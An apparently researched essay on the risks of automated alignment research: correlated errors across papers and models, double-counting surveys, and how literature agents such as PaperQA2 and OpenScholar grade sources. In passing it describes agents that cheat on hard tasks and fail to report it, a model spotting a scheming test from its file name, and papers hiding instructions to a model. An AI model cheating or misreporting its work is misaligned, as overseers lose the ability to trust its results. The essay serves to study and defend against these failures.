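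Some of this research is easy to check, such as a proof or the code for an experiment. Other tasks are "fuzzy", meaning they have no clear criteria for success. People judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise, meaning human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. Examples are deciding how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about real-world behaviour, and combining dozens of such results into a single probability.

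An output-level failure is an error in an individual piece of research that nobody notices. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests a model for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model can tell that it is being tested. The model behaves well and the agent reports a reassuring result. A reviewer might not think to check the file name, since a human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake. Training agents to produce work that human judges approve of can make such errors harder to find, because the remaining errors will tend to be the ones that judges miss.

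An assessment that combines many papers can be wrong even if each paper is correct within its stated uncertainty. Suppose ten papers each provide some evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten conclusions lose their support at once, so the risk is much higher than it would be if the papers were independent. Agents that share weights, training data and a training process may make the same errors. Human reviewers also share biases, and whole fields share methods and assumptions. Developers could base the assessment on a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine, but they would then have to trust the person or agent that chose those papers.

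Scientists usually correct shared mistakes through trial and error. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. The mistake did little harm in the meantime. But researchers could discover a shared mistake in a safety assessment after developers have deployed a dangerous system, and the developers may not get a second attempt. This part of the argument is most convincing for systems that could do irreversible damage. Mistakes about weaker models do less harm, and researchers can learn from them, although Bowkis and colleagues warn that methods which work on weaker models may fail on more capable ones.

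### Five surveys of one experiment

Bowkis and colleagues' point about aggregation also applies to survey papers, which they do not discuss. If five surveys repeat the result of one experiment, they provide only as much evidence as that experiment.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a training method stops large models from deceiving their users. An experiment then produces a result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule gives

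new odds = old odds × 3

A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. An experiment that triples these odds makes them 3 to 9, or 25%. If a literature-review system reads five surveys correctly but treats their reports of this one result as five independent experiments, it triples the odds five times, to 243 to 9, or 96%.

A survey adds evidence if its authors checked the experiment, for instance by rerunning the code. A thin survey includes no such check, and Lin and colleagues found that recent surveys on similar topics share most of their references, so a system could easily come across the same result several times. The double counting is easy to spot if all five surveys cite the experiment, but harder if they cite one another or if five separate experiments all used the same faulty benchmark.

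### How many sources is a group worth?

In cases like the faulty benchmark, the sources are neither copies nor fully independent. A formula from sampling statistics estimates how many independent sources they are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of any two sources have a correlation of r, then n sources are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. The correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6, independent sources. Adding more sources hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

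*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of an average, a measure of how far the average is likely to stray. If each source has variance v and the errors are independent, the average of n sources has variance v/n. If the errors have pairwise correlation r, they cancel less well, and the variance becomes v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the number of independent sources whose average would have the same variance.

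Even a modest correlation can have a large effect on a conclusion. The table uses the earlier claim that started at 10%, now with ten sources that all report the same figure. Each source alone would triple the odds. The last column also assumes that the errors follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of sources | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | over 99.9% |
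| 0.2 | 3.6 | 85% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 38% |
| 1 | 1 | 25% |

The formula assumes that all sources are equally reliable and every pair is equally correlated, but a real literature might contain eight papers from one laboratory and two from its critics. The effective number also measures the precision of an average, not the chance that a majority is right. A few good sources can be more useful than a larger and more independent group. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested language models as judges of which of two responses was better. The majority vote of three leading models, with an effective number of 1.4, was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed group of eleven, which included weaker models, had an effective number of 3.8 but was right only 91.5% of the time.

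Correlations can also change. A reader of Bowkis and colleagues' summary on the discussion site LessWrong compared the problem to the pricing of complex debt before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had estimated correlations from a period when house prices only rose, so the estimates failed when prices fell. Bowkis and colleagues write that if a new AI agent learned to manipulate its own training, all the papers that had assumed this was impossible would fail at once.

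Estimating r, the correlation between sources' errors, requires checking the sources against questions with known answers and recording which ones they both get wrong. Counting shared references is not enough. Two surveys that cite mostly the same papers may still make unrelated errors, because each author read the papers carefully and slipped in different places, while surveys with no references in common may make the same error because the same language model wrote both.

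### Do language models make the same mistakes?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used nine language models from seven families as judges, giving them 1,000 pairs of sentences and asking whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

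Across this test and two similar ones, Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would have an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8, about twice that of the models. The comparison probably favors people, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer, so a mistake that most people shared counted as correct.

Using models from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, although each was right more than 90% of the time. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Across six leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between Gemini models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found that small models from one family were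 not distinguishably more alike in their errors than models from different families. However, the earlier *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of several hundred models, found that models from the same developer agreed more on wrong answers. It also found more agreement between accurate models, so better models may not be more independent reviewers.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. That range comes from earlier work, whose questions may have been more or less likely to produce shared errors.

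All these tests involve short questions with known answers. An agent that writes a research paper makes many more decisions and can run experiments, which might make its errors more varied. Nobody seems to have measured r for alignment papers written by agents. Machine-made research will plausibly share more errors than human research, but the evidence for this is indirect.

### Human errors and repeated experiments

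Human literatures have the same problem. In the muscle disease research that Greenberg traced, all four experiments supporting the popular claim came from one laboratory. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers share biases. Automation therefore doesn't create the problem, but it could make it worse. Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, argues that human science is trustworthy because independent groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of a field's research, there might be no independent group left to object.

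Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he suggests asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times. This would catch coding mistakes and lucky results, but it would be much less effective against errors that come from the model's training, because every replication could repeat them. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model provided only as much information as one to two independent ratings. A replication by another team with a different method and benchmark would be far more informative than ten more runs of the original experiment.

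Tracing a claim to its origin solves the problem of the five surveys, since a system that finds the one experiment behind them can return to 25%. Tracing helps less with an assumption that every paper makes and none mentions. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter describes prototypes of an interface that would list the datasets and assumptions that projects share, so that a fault in one dataset would cast doubt on every project that used it. The commenter has not yet found a version useful in practice.

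### Can measurement avoid the problem?

Leike also argues that many alignment problems are already measurable. For instance, automated audits can estimate how often a model misbehaves, and agents can work to lower that rate. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), expects people to evaluate experimental alignment research fairly well, because it resembles ordinary science. He worries more about research that experiments and formal methods cannot check.

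This objection holds for narrow questions, such as whether a training method makes a model less sycophantic on a particular test. Rerunning the test provides better evidence than any number of surveys. The objection fails for the overall safety assessment, because somebody still has to judge how well the tests predict behaviour in situations that nobody can safely try. Leike concedes that Anthropic's team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite working on them for much of the year. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that AI is rapidly automating the technical work, and that the main bottleneck is a similar human judgement about whether a precise question captures the original worry.

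Another commenter, who tests AI systems that control physical machines, points out that developers can measure whether their tests covered the relevant situations. Such measurements would leave less to human judgement, but the commenter acknowledges that they do not address the problem of correlated evidence.

### Plausible but poor research

Some people expect readers to trust machine-made research less. One commenter on the LessWrong summary argued that the paper gives too much weight to overconfidence and too little to bad evidence. In the commenter's view, people will know that some of the work is poor but not which parts, so millions of AI papers might persuade them only as much as thousands of human ones would. The main harm would then be wasted effort.

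A cautious reader has to discount the literature as a whole, not just each paper. If a reader multiplies the odds of a claim by only 1.5 for each paper, instead of 3, but treats ten papers as independent, a claim that starts at 10% ends at 86%. If all ten papers repeat a single result, the probability should rise only to 14%.

Abram Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) discusses a more worrying case, in which readers cannot tell that the work is poor. Demski quotes John Wentworth's argument that a laboratory might ask AI how to align superintelligence, receive an answer that looks fine at first glance, and build the system because it cannot safely test the answer. Demski thinks models produce convincing answers rather than correct ones when the two conflict.

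A commenter objected that an AI that produces slop doesn't work very well, so its ideas for making itself more powerful should fail too. Demski replied that developers can quickly test whether such an idea has an immediate benefit and discard it if it doesn't. They can't test long-term effects as quickly, so a system could become more capable while its safety work remained poor. This answers the objection if capability is easier to test than safety.

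The same commenter made a better point, that an AI's honest "I don't know" also leaves the safety problem unsolved, and a laboratory might go ahead anyway. Demski agrees that this matters. Misleading research does the most harm when the people in charge would have stopped if they had known how weak the evidence was.

Demski's evidence was mostly flawed proofs by models of the time, which are a poor guide to current models. More recently, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes agents that cheat on very difficult tasks without making this clear, and later agents on the same project that often fail to report the cheating, probably in part because misleading write-ups have convinced them. This is one researcher's experience, not a measurement, but it suggests how agents could share an error that was not in their training, since each new agent starts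 from what the last one wrote.

Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) proposes testing agents before trusting them. Developers could withhold all training data from after 2020, then check whether the agents can make accurate forecasts and discover the key results of later years. Giving several agents the same questions would also show how often they make the same mistakes, which would provide an estimate of r. Bowkis and colleagues suggest similar tests, including a test of whether agents can correctly combine evidence about related events. An agent that did well would deserve more trust, but people would already have answered every test question, and the agent might make different errors on questions that nobody has answered.

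## How a research system can judge its sources

The librarian agents in Chen and colleagues' system grade papers for relevance but not for reliability. Some systems that answer scientific questions from the literature also check a paper's citations, journal or any retraction notice. Their developers have measured how accurate the answers are, but apparently not whether these signals improve accuracy.

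### Signals in PaperQA2, OpenScholar and Asta

*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes PaperQA2, an open-source agent from the non-profit FutureHouse. PaperQA2 turns a question into keywords, collects matching papers and splits them into passages. A language model then summarises the 30 closest passages and scores each one out of 10. The model also receives each paper's citation count and journal, but it is instructed to score only relevance and gets no guidance on how much a famous journal should count.

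PaperQA2 can also follow citations from any paper with a passage that scored at least 8, back to the works that paper cites and forward to later papers that cite it. It selects up to twelve of these works, favouring those connected to several starting papers and using citation counts to break ties. In 45% of cases it had only one starting paper, so every candidate was tied and, if there were more than twelve, it selected the most cited. Following citations forward is a good way to find a failed replication, but one posted last month will have hardly any citations, so PaperQA2 could easily miss it.

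On a test of 248 biology questions, PaperQA2 got 66% right, compared with 68% for people with a science doctorate or studying for one. It declined to answer about a fifth of the questions. When it did answer, it was right 85% of the time, compared with 74% for the people. The question writers looked for facts that appear in only one paper, so the test measures whether a system can find the right passage, not whether it can choose between papers that disagree. Skarlinski and colleagues also tested the system with various parts removed. They found that following citations helped it find the right papers, but they did not test it without the citation counts and journal names.

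In another experiment, the team used PaperQA2 to look for contradictions between biology papers. Experts agreed with 70% of the 100 contradictions they checked. In one case, a 2010 study had linked a protein called LEF1 with longer survival in bowel cancer, while a 2011 study linked it with shorter survival. The experts were told not to judge the quality of the evidence, so this experiment does not show whether the system can tell which study to believe.

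The current version of PaperQA2 checks for retractions and attaches a short note on quality to each reference. An example in Edison Scientific's *PaperQA2* documentation lists an article's 243 citations and describes its source as a "domain leading peer-reviewed journal". The successor, PaperQA3, also checks whether a journal is predatory, meaning that it charges authors fees without doing proper peer review. White, Braza and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing PaperQA3*, say that giving the model this information counters its "sycophantic tendency to believe all sources". That is plausible, and PaperQA3 scored well above PaperQA2 on the company's benchmarks. But PaperQA3 can also read figures and has more freedom to decide what to inspect, so the improvement may not be due to the quality checks at all.

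*Kosmos* (2025) uses the same literature agent and alternates between searching papers and analysing data. According to Scripps AI Enablement, scientists judged 79.4% of 102 statements from three Kosmos reports to be supported. Some of those statements rested on data analysis, so the figure does not measure how well the system chooses papers.

OpenScholar relies more directly on popularity. The system, described in Asai, He and colleagues' *OpenScholar* (2024), searches 45 million open-access papers and uses citation counts twice. Its keyword search keeps the ten most cited papers for each keyword, and its final ranking adds a citation score to each passage's relevance score. It takes at most three passages from any one paper, which prevents a long survey from dominating an answer, although ten overlapping surveys could still supply thirty passages. Experts preferred answers from two versions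 of OpenScholar to answers written by other experts 51% and 70% of the time. *Nature* published the system in February 2026, and Nature Asia's *Improving AI-guided reviews of scientific literature* (2026) describes its citation accuracy as similar to that of human experts. A citation counts as accurate if the cited passage supports the sentence, even if the cited paper is poor.

Asta, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), includes two of the institute's older tools under new names (Price, 2025, *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2) Announces Launch of Asta*). One of them, Paper Finder, ranks papers by relevance but also tends to favour recent and highly cited work, according to Tay in *Ai2 Paper Finder and Futurehouse PaperQA2*. Users can change the balance by putting words such as "recent" or "early" in the query. This is sensible because a search for a field's founding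 papers and a search for last month's contrary results need opposite settings. The other tool, which writes short reviews, searches 100 million abstracts but only 12.4 million full texts, according to Ai2, so for most papers it has no access to the conditions and limitations that authors leave out of the abstract.

### How the signals would work for alignment research

Peer review catches some basic mistakes, and a reviewer who knows the field may notice that an experiment lacks a comparison. But a research system that required peer review would exclude many of alignment's primary sources, and it would still let in careless work. Most of the hallucinated references that Zhao and colleagues tracked remained after journal publication. Authors can also get around the requirement by paying a journal that accepts almost anything.

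Filtering by venue is meant to exclude predatory journals, but OpenAlex points out that no authoritative list of them exists and that people disagree about what belongs on one. Good research can also be missing from traditional indexes because it is not in English or comes from a poorer country. In alignment, safety reports published on a laboratory's website have no journal, so a system that marks down sources without one would mark down documents such as OpenAI's system cards.

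A high citation count shows that other researchers have noticed a paper, which helps someone looking for a field's founding works, but it is much weaker evidence that the result is true. In the muscle disease research that Greenberg traced, ranking papers by citations would have put the contrary experiments last. New papers also start with no citations, and authors can buy or arrange citations.

An author's publication record is some evidence of care, since researchers with few earlier papers were more likely to cite works that don't exist. But relying on it is unfair to newcomers, and alignment has many of them. Author profiles also often merge people with similar names, so a system could easily credit one researcher with another's work. A weak paper can also look more reliable than it is if it lists a well-known co-author who contributed little.

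A system should always check for retraction notices, because excluding retracted papers rarely discards good work. Even careful reviewers can miss a notice. Brossier and colleagues had to remove a retracted paper from their survey after screening it. Search tools can miss notices too, as MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* shows in a test of three tools with one retracted article. Consensus gave no warning, although it linked to the publisher's page, which showed one. SciSpace did not find the retraction notice, and Elicit did somewhat better. Alignment research has a bigger problem, because preprints and forum posts seldom get formal notices. İlter withdrew the misleading 17% figure by posting a new version under the same identifier, and a search for retractions could miss that change.

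Machine-text detection is the least useful signal for judging quality, because it also flags good research worded with a model's help. Authors can also avoid detection by rewriting the text without improving the experiment.

### Can a language model rate a paper?

A model that reads the whole paper could in principle avoid most of these problems, because it would judge the experiment instead of its reputation, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. In *BadScientist* (2025), an AI agent wrote unsound papers, and language models acting as reviewers accepted many of them. The reviewers sometimes noticed signs of misconduct and still gave a score high enough for acceptance, so a system that kept only the overall score would lose these warnings.

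The judge in Yang and colleagues' tests of DeepSurvey likewise gave good marks to surveys with many unsupported claims. Both results suggest that models rate papers highly for looking like good research.

Skarlinski and colleagues also had five experts and PaperQA2 read the same passages and decide whether these contradicted a claim. The experts agreed with one another 75.5% of the time but with the system only 60.4% of the time, and the team suspected that the system was overconfident. PaperQA2 dates from 2024, and current models are much more capable. They may also be better at rating papers, but that needs testing on papers whose faults are already known.

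Asking a model narrow questions about a paper is probably safer than asking it for an overall rating. The model can look up how many AI systems an experiment tested, whether it included an untrained comparison and how many times the team ran it. A person can check those answers in a few minutes, but not a score like "7 out of 10". Authors can still lie about what they did. They can also hide instructions to the model in the text, so a research system should never treat anything in a paper as a command.

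Asking several models may not help much, since they often share the same weaknesses.

### Agreement shows that a paper exists

Agreement among models is more useful for catching phantom citations. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, March 2026) audited 69,557 citations from ten commercial language models, none of which could search the web. Naser asked the models for papers on 101 topics in engineering, climate science, medicine and AI, then looked for each paper in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.

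| How many models cited the title | Share matched to a real work |
|---|---|
| One | 16.5% |
| Two | 87.4% |
| Three or more | 95.6% |

A cited title is more likely to be real if several models produce it, because two models seldom invent the same title by chance, while a real paper appears in the training data of many models. Repetition also helps when one model is asked three times. Titles that came up only once matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for titles that came up at least twice.

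Naser overstates the improvement from 16.5% to 95.6% by describing it as a gain over trusting a single model, because the 16.5% covers only the titles that no other model produced. A user who trusted everything from one model would have done much better, since 43% to 89% of citations matched a real work, depending on the model.

Some prompts also gave the models a list of papers and asked them to choose five. Models that see the same list will naturally agree, and the papers on it are presumably real. When models had to recall papers unaided, 55.0% of citations failed to match if Naser asked for founding works and 74.1% if Naser asked for recent ones. The failure rate for the whole collection was only 42%, which suggests that at least 24% of the citations came from the lists. Agreement might therefore be less reliable when models work entirely from memory.

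The audit tested whether papers exist, not whether they are good. A famous study with a bad design would pass, because every model was trained on text about it. Requiring models to agree may even exclude good new research. The real papers these models cited had median citation counts of 359 to about 1,130, depending on the model, while Naser puts the typical paper in these fields at 50 to 100. A system that kept only papers named by three models would lose most papers published in the past month, including any failed replications.

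Naser also trained a classifier to spot invented references from their wording alone. It was right 79% of the time, partly because invented references tend to list fewer authors. The classifier is useful as a quick first filter, but it could wrongly flag work by a single author, and invented references could easily evade it by listing more names. Looking up the reference is more reliable, and is usually the better choice for a system that can search the web.

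### A procedure for checking claims

The procedure below combines practices from working systems and human reviews with lessons from the audits. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Use surveys to find papers, but don't count them as evidence for the results they summarise.
2. Trace each claim to its primary source.
3. Open the source. Check that it exists, that it supports the claim and that its authors have not corrected or withdrawn the result.
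4. Grade the design. Note which models the researchers tested, what they compared them with, how they measured success and how many times they ran the experiment.
5. Search for later work that disagrees.
6. Group sources that rely on the same experiment, data or untested assumption, and count each group as little more than one source.
7. Record the claim with its conditions, a confidence level and the reason for it.
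8. If a mistake would be costly, ask a person to read the source, or run an experiment.

Step 3 sometimes requires reading a paper's figures as well as its text. White and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Many researchers considered one of its components essential, but removing it had only a modest effect on accuracy. The paper shows this in a figure but not in the text, so a system that reads only text would miss it.

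For step 6, PaperQA2 can filter out papers with similar names before it gathers evidence. The team turned this setting on when the system wrote encyclopedia articles, to get more varied sources. It could remove some near-identical surveys, but it would miss two papers that report the same experiment under different titles, which can be found only by comparing their methods and data. Shared assumptions are even harder to find, as the problem of correlated evidence in safety assessments shows.

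A research system should assign a confidence level to each claim rather than to a whole paper, because a paper may provide good evidence that a method works on one model and very little that it works on others.

### Tracing a percentage

Tracing a statistic to its source can show that apparently separate reports rest on the same evidence. Onweller and colleagues write that commercial models hallucinate between 11% and 57% of citations, and they credit a 2026 paper by Yuan and others. Naser's audit of ten commercial models found rates from 11.4% to 56.8%, so the range very probably comes from that audit. Onweller and colleagues may have confused two references, or Yuan's paper may repeat Naser's result. In either case, a system that treated Onweller's and Yuan's papers as separate confirmations of Naser's result would count one audit three times.

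The next step is to see what Naser measured. Each citation received up to 100 points for how well its title, authors and year matched a real work, and anything below 80 counted as hallucinated. But 58% of these failures scored between 65 and 79. A model with web search checked 75 citations from that range and found that 71 were real works, mostly papers with a few details wrong.

Counting that range as real lowers the rates to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and the overall rate from 42% to 17%. Those figures still include the prompts that supplied a list. A careful entry would say that ten small and mid-sized models, without web search, produced citations that matched no real work 9% to 24% of the time under a lenient standard, and that the rate was probably higher when they worked from memory. That is less memorable than "11% to 57%", but it would stop an agent from applying the figure to a current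 research system that looks up its references.

### Tracing a claim about sycophancy

A survey might state that consistency training stops sycophancy and jailbreaks, with *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), a Google DeepMind preprint, as its primary source. According to its title, the method only helps stop them, so the survey has made the claim stronger.

The method trains a model to ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt. Researchers ask the model a plain question and keep the answer. They then add something that shouldn't change the answer, such as the user's mistaken opinion, and train the model to answer as it did before. One version trains the model to repeat its earlier words, and the other trains it to keep its internal activity the same.

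| Step | What the system might record |
|---|---|
| Origin | The version that repeats earlier words comes from a 2024 paper by Chua and others. The DeepMind team introduced the other version. |
| Models | Gemini 2.5 Flash and smaller Gemma models |
| Measures | How often the model adopts a user's wrong answer, and how often a jailbreak succeeds |
| Result | Both versions reduced sycophancy about equally. Repeating earlier words worked better against jailbreaks. |
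| Later evidence | Mixed, and mostly indirect |
| Confidence | Moderate for the models tested, low for others |

The record should also give the size of the effect for each model, because "helps" could describe a large effect or a small one. Looking up the arXiv identifier would have revealed that one of Chen and colleagues' agents made a faulty reference to Chua's method. Checking references would also show that the 2024 and 2025 papers come from different teams, so together they are stronger evidence than two surveys that cite the same experiment.

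The main evidence against the DeepMind result comes from Chen and colleagues' work on sycophancy in small models. Agents restricted to supervised fine-tuning, which includes training a model to repeat its earlier answers, did far worse than agents that could use any method. This is a good reason not to assume that consistency training will work well on a small model. But it does not refute the DeepMind result, because the models and tests were different, each training run lasted only half an hour, and the agents may never have tried consistency training in the right form.

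The system's next step should depend on the decision. An agent looking for ideas can try the method, since a failed attempt takes only half an hour on one GPU. A company that plans to rely on the method to protect a public chatbot should have someone read the paper and test the method on that chatbot, using jailbreaks that were not in the training data. This evidence would not justify claiming that the method prevents deception or scheming, because neither measure tests for them.

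### Expert reports and forum posts

Unlike a thin survey, the International AI Safety Report covers a wide range of evidence on what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. Specialists write it for governments, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. It is a good place to learn which questions researchers consider open and to find their main sources.

A report that describes an existing study adds its authors' judgement of how far to trust that study, but it doesn't count as a second experiment. The judgement can be valuable if they explain their reasons and have examined the study closely. A research system could record it separately as expert opinion. The system should also record the date, since an assessment of AI capabilities can go out of date within months.

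The report would probably score unevenly on reputation signals, because it has well-known authors but did not appear in a journal. Most forum posts would score worse, with no peer review, no venue and few formal citations. Yet a post can be the primary source for an experiment, with code that anyone can run and critical comments underneath. The comments can matter as much as the post. A reader commenting on Arb Research's review of technical AI safety pointed out the invented titles.

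The procedure would accept Redwood Research's April 2026 post about agents that cheat as a primary source and grade it as one researcher's experience. That is fairly good evidence that such behaviour happens, but poor evidence of how often. Rejecting the post for lack of peer review would mean losing an early warning, and a system that accepted it without a grade might present an anecdote as a general finding. Forum votes would not be enough to grade the post, because readers also vote for posts that are well written or that they already agree with.

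### The cost of checking, and the case for preprints

Skarlinski and colleagues put the cost of PaperQA2 at $1 to $3 per question in 2024. At that price, checking 200 claims in a literature review would cost $200 to $600. A 48-hour run of Chen and colleagues' system costs about $960 in model fees, so checking them all would add 20% to 60% to the cost of the first run. Later runs on the same problem could reuse the results.

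A system also needs to avoid overloading the model that checks claims. Onweller and colleagues found that as a model made more searches, pages supported fewer of its claims. Giving each claim its own short search may therefore work better than asking one agent to check all 200.

Human time is scarcer. Checking the 20 most important of the 200 claims for half an hour each would take a specialist ten hours. Most claims in a review do not need this. A wrong date in the background section does little harm, and an agent can test a recommended training method itself. The specialist's time is better spent checking warnings and claims about what a benchmark measures, because the agents' own experiments are unlikely to correct errors in them.

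OpenAlex gives a good reason to include preprints, even though excluding them would reduce the work of judging sources. Users can always filter out weak material later, but they cannot add what a database never collected. OpenAlex also notes that combining several small studies can reveal an effect even when each study is too weak to settle the question alone. In alignment, a short preprint reporting that a safeguard failed on one model might be the only public evidence of the failure.

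Including preprints adds to the work of checking, and overlapping surveys can also crowd the original experiments out of the search results. A system could reduce this crowding by searching for surveys and primary sources separately and reserving most of the results for primary sources. It could also mark preprints, as Brossier and colleagues do, so that readers can see which evidence has not been peer reviewed.
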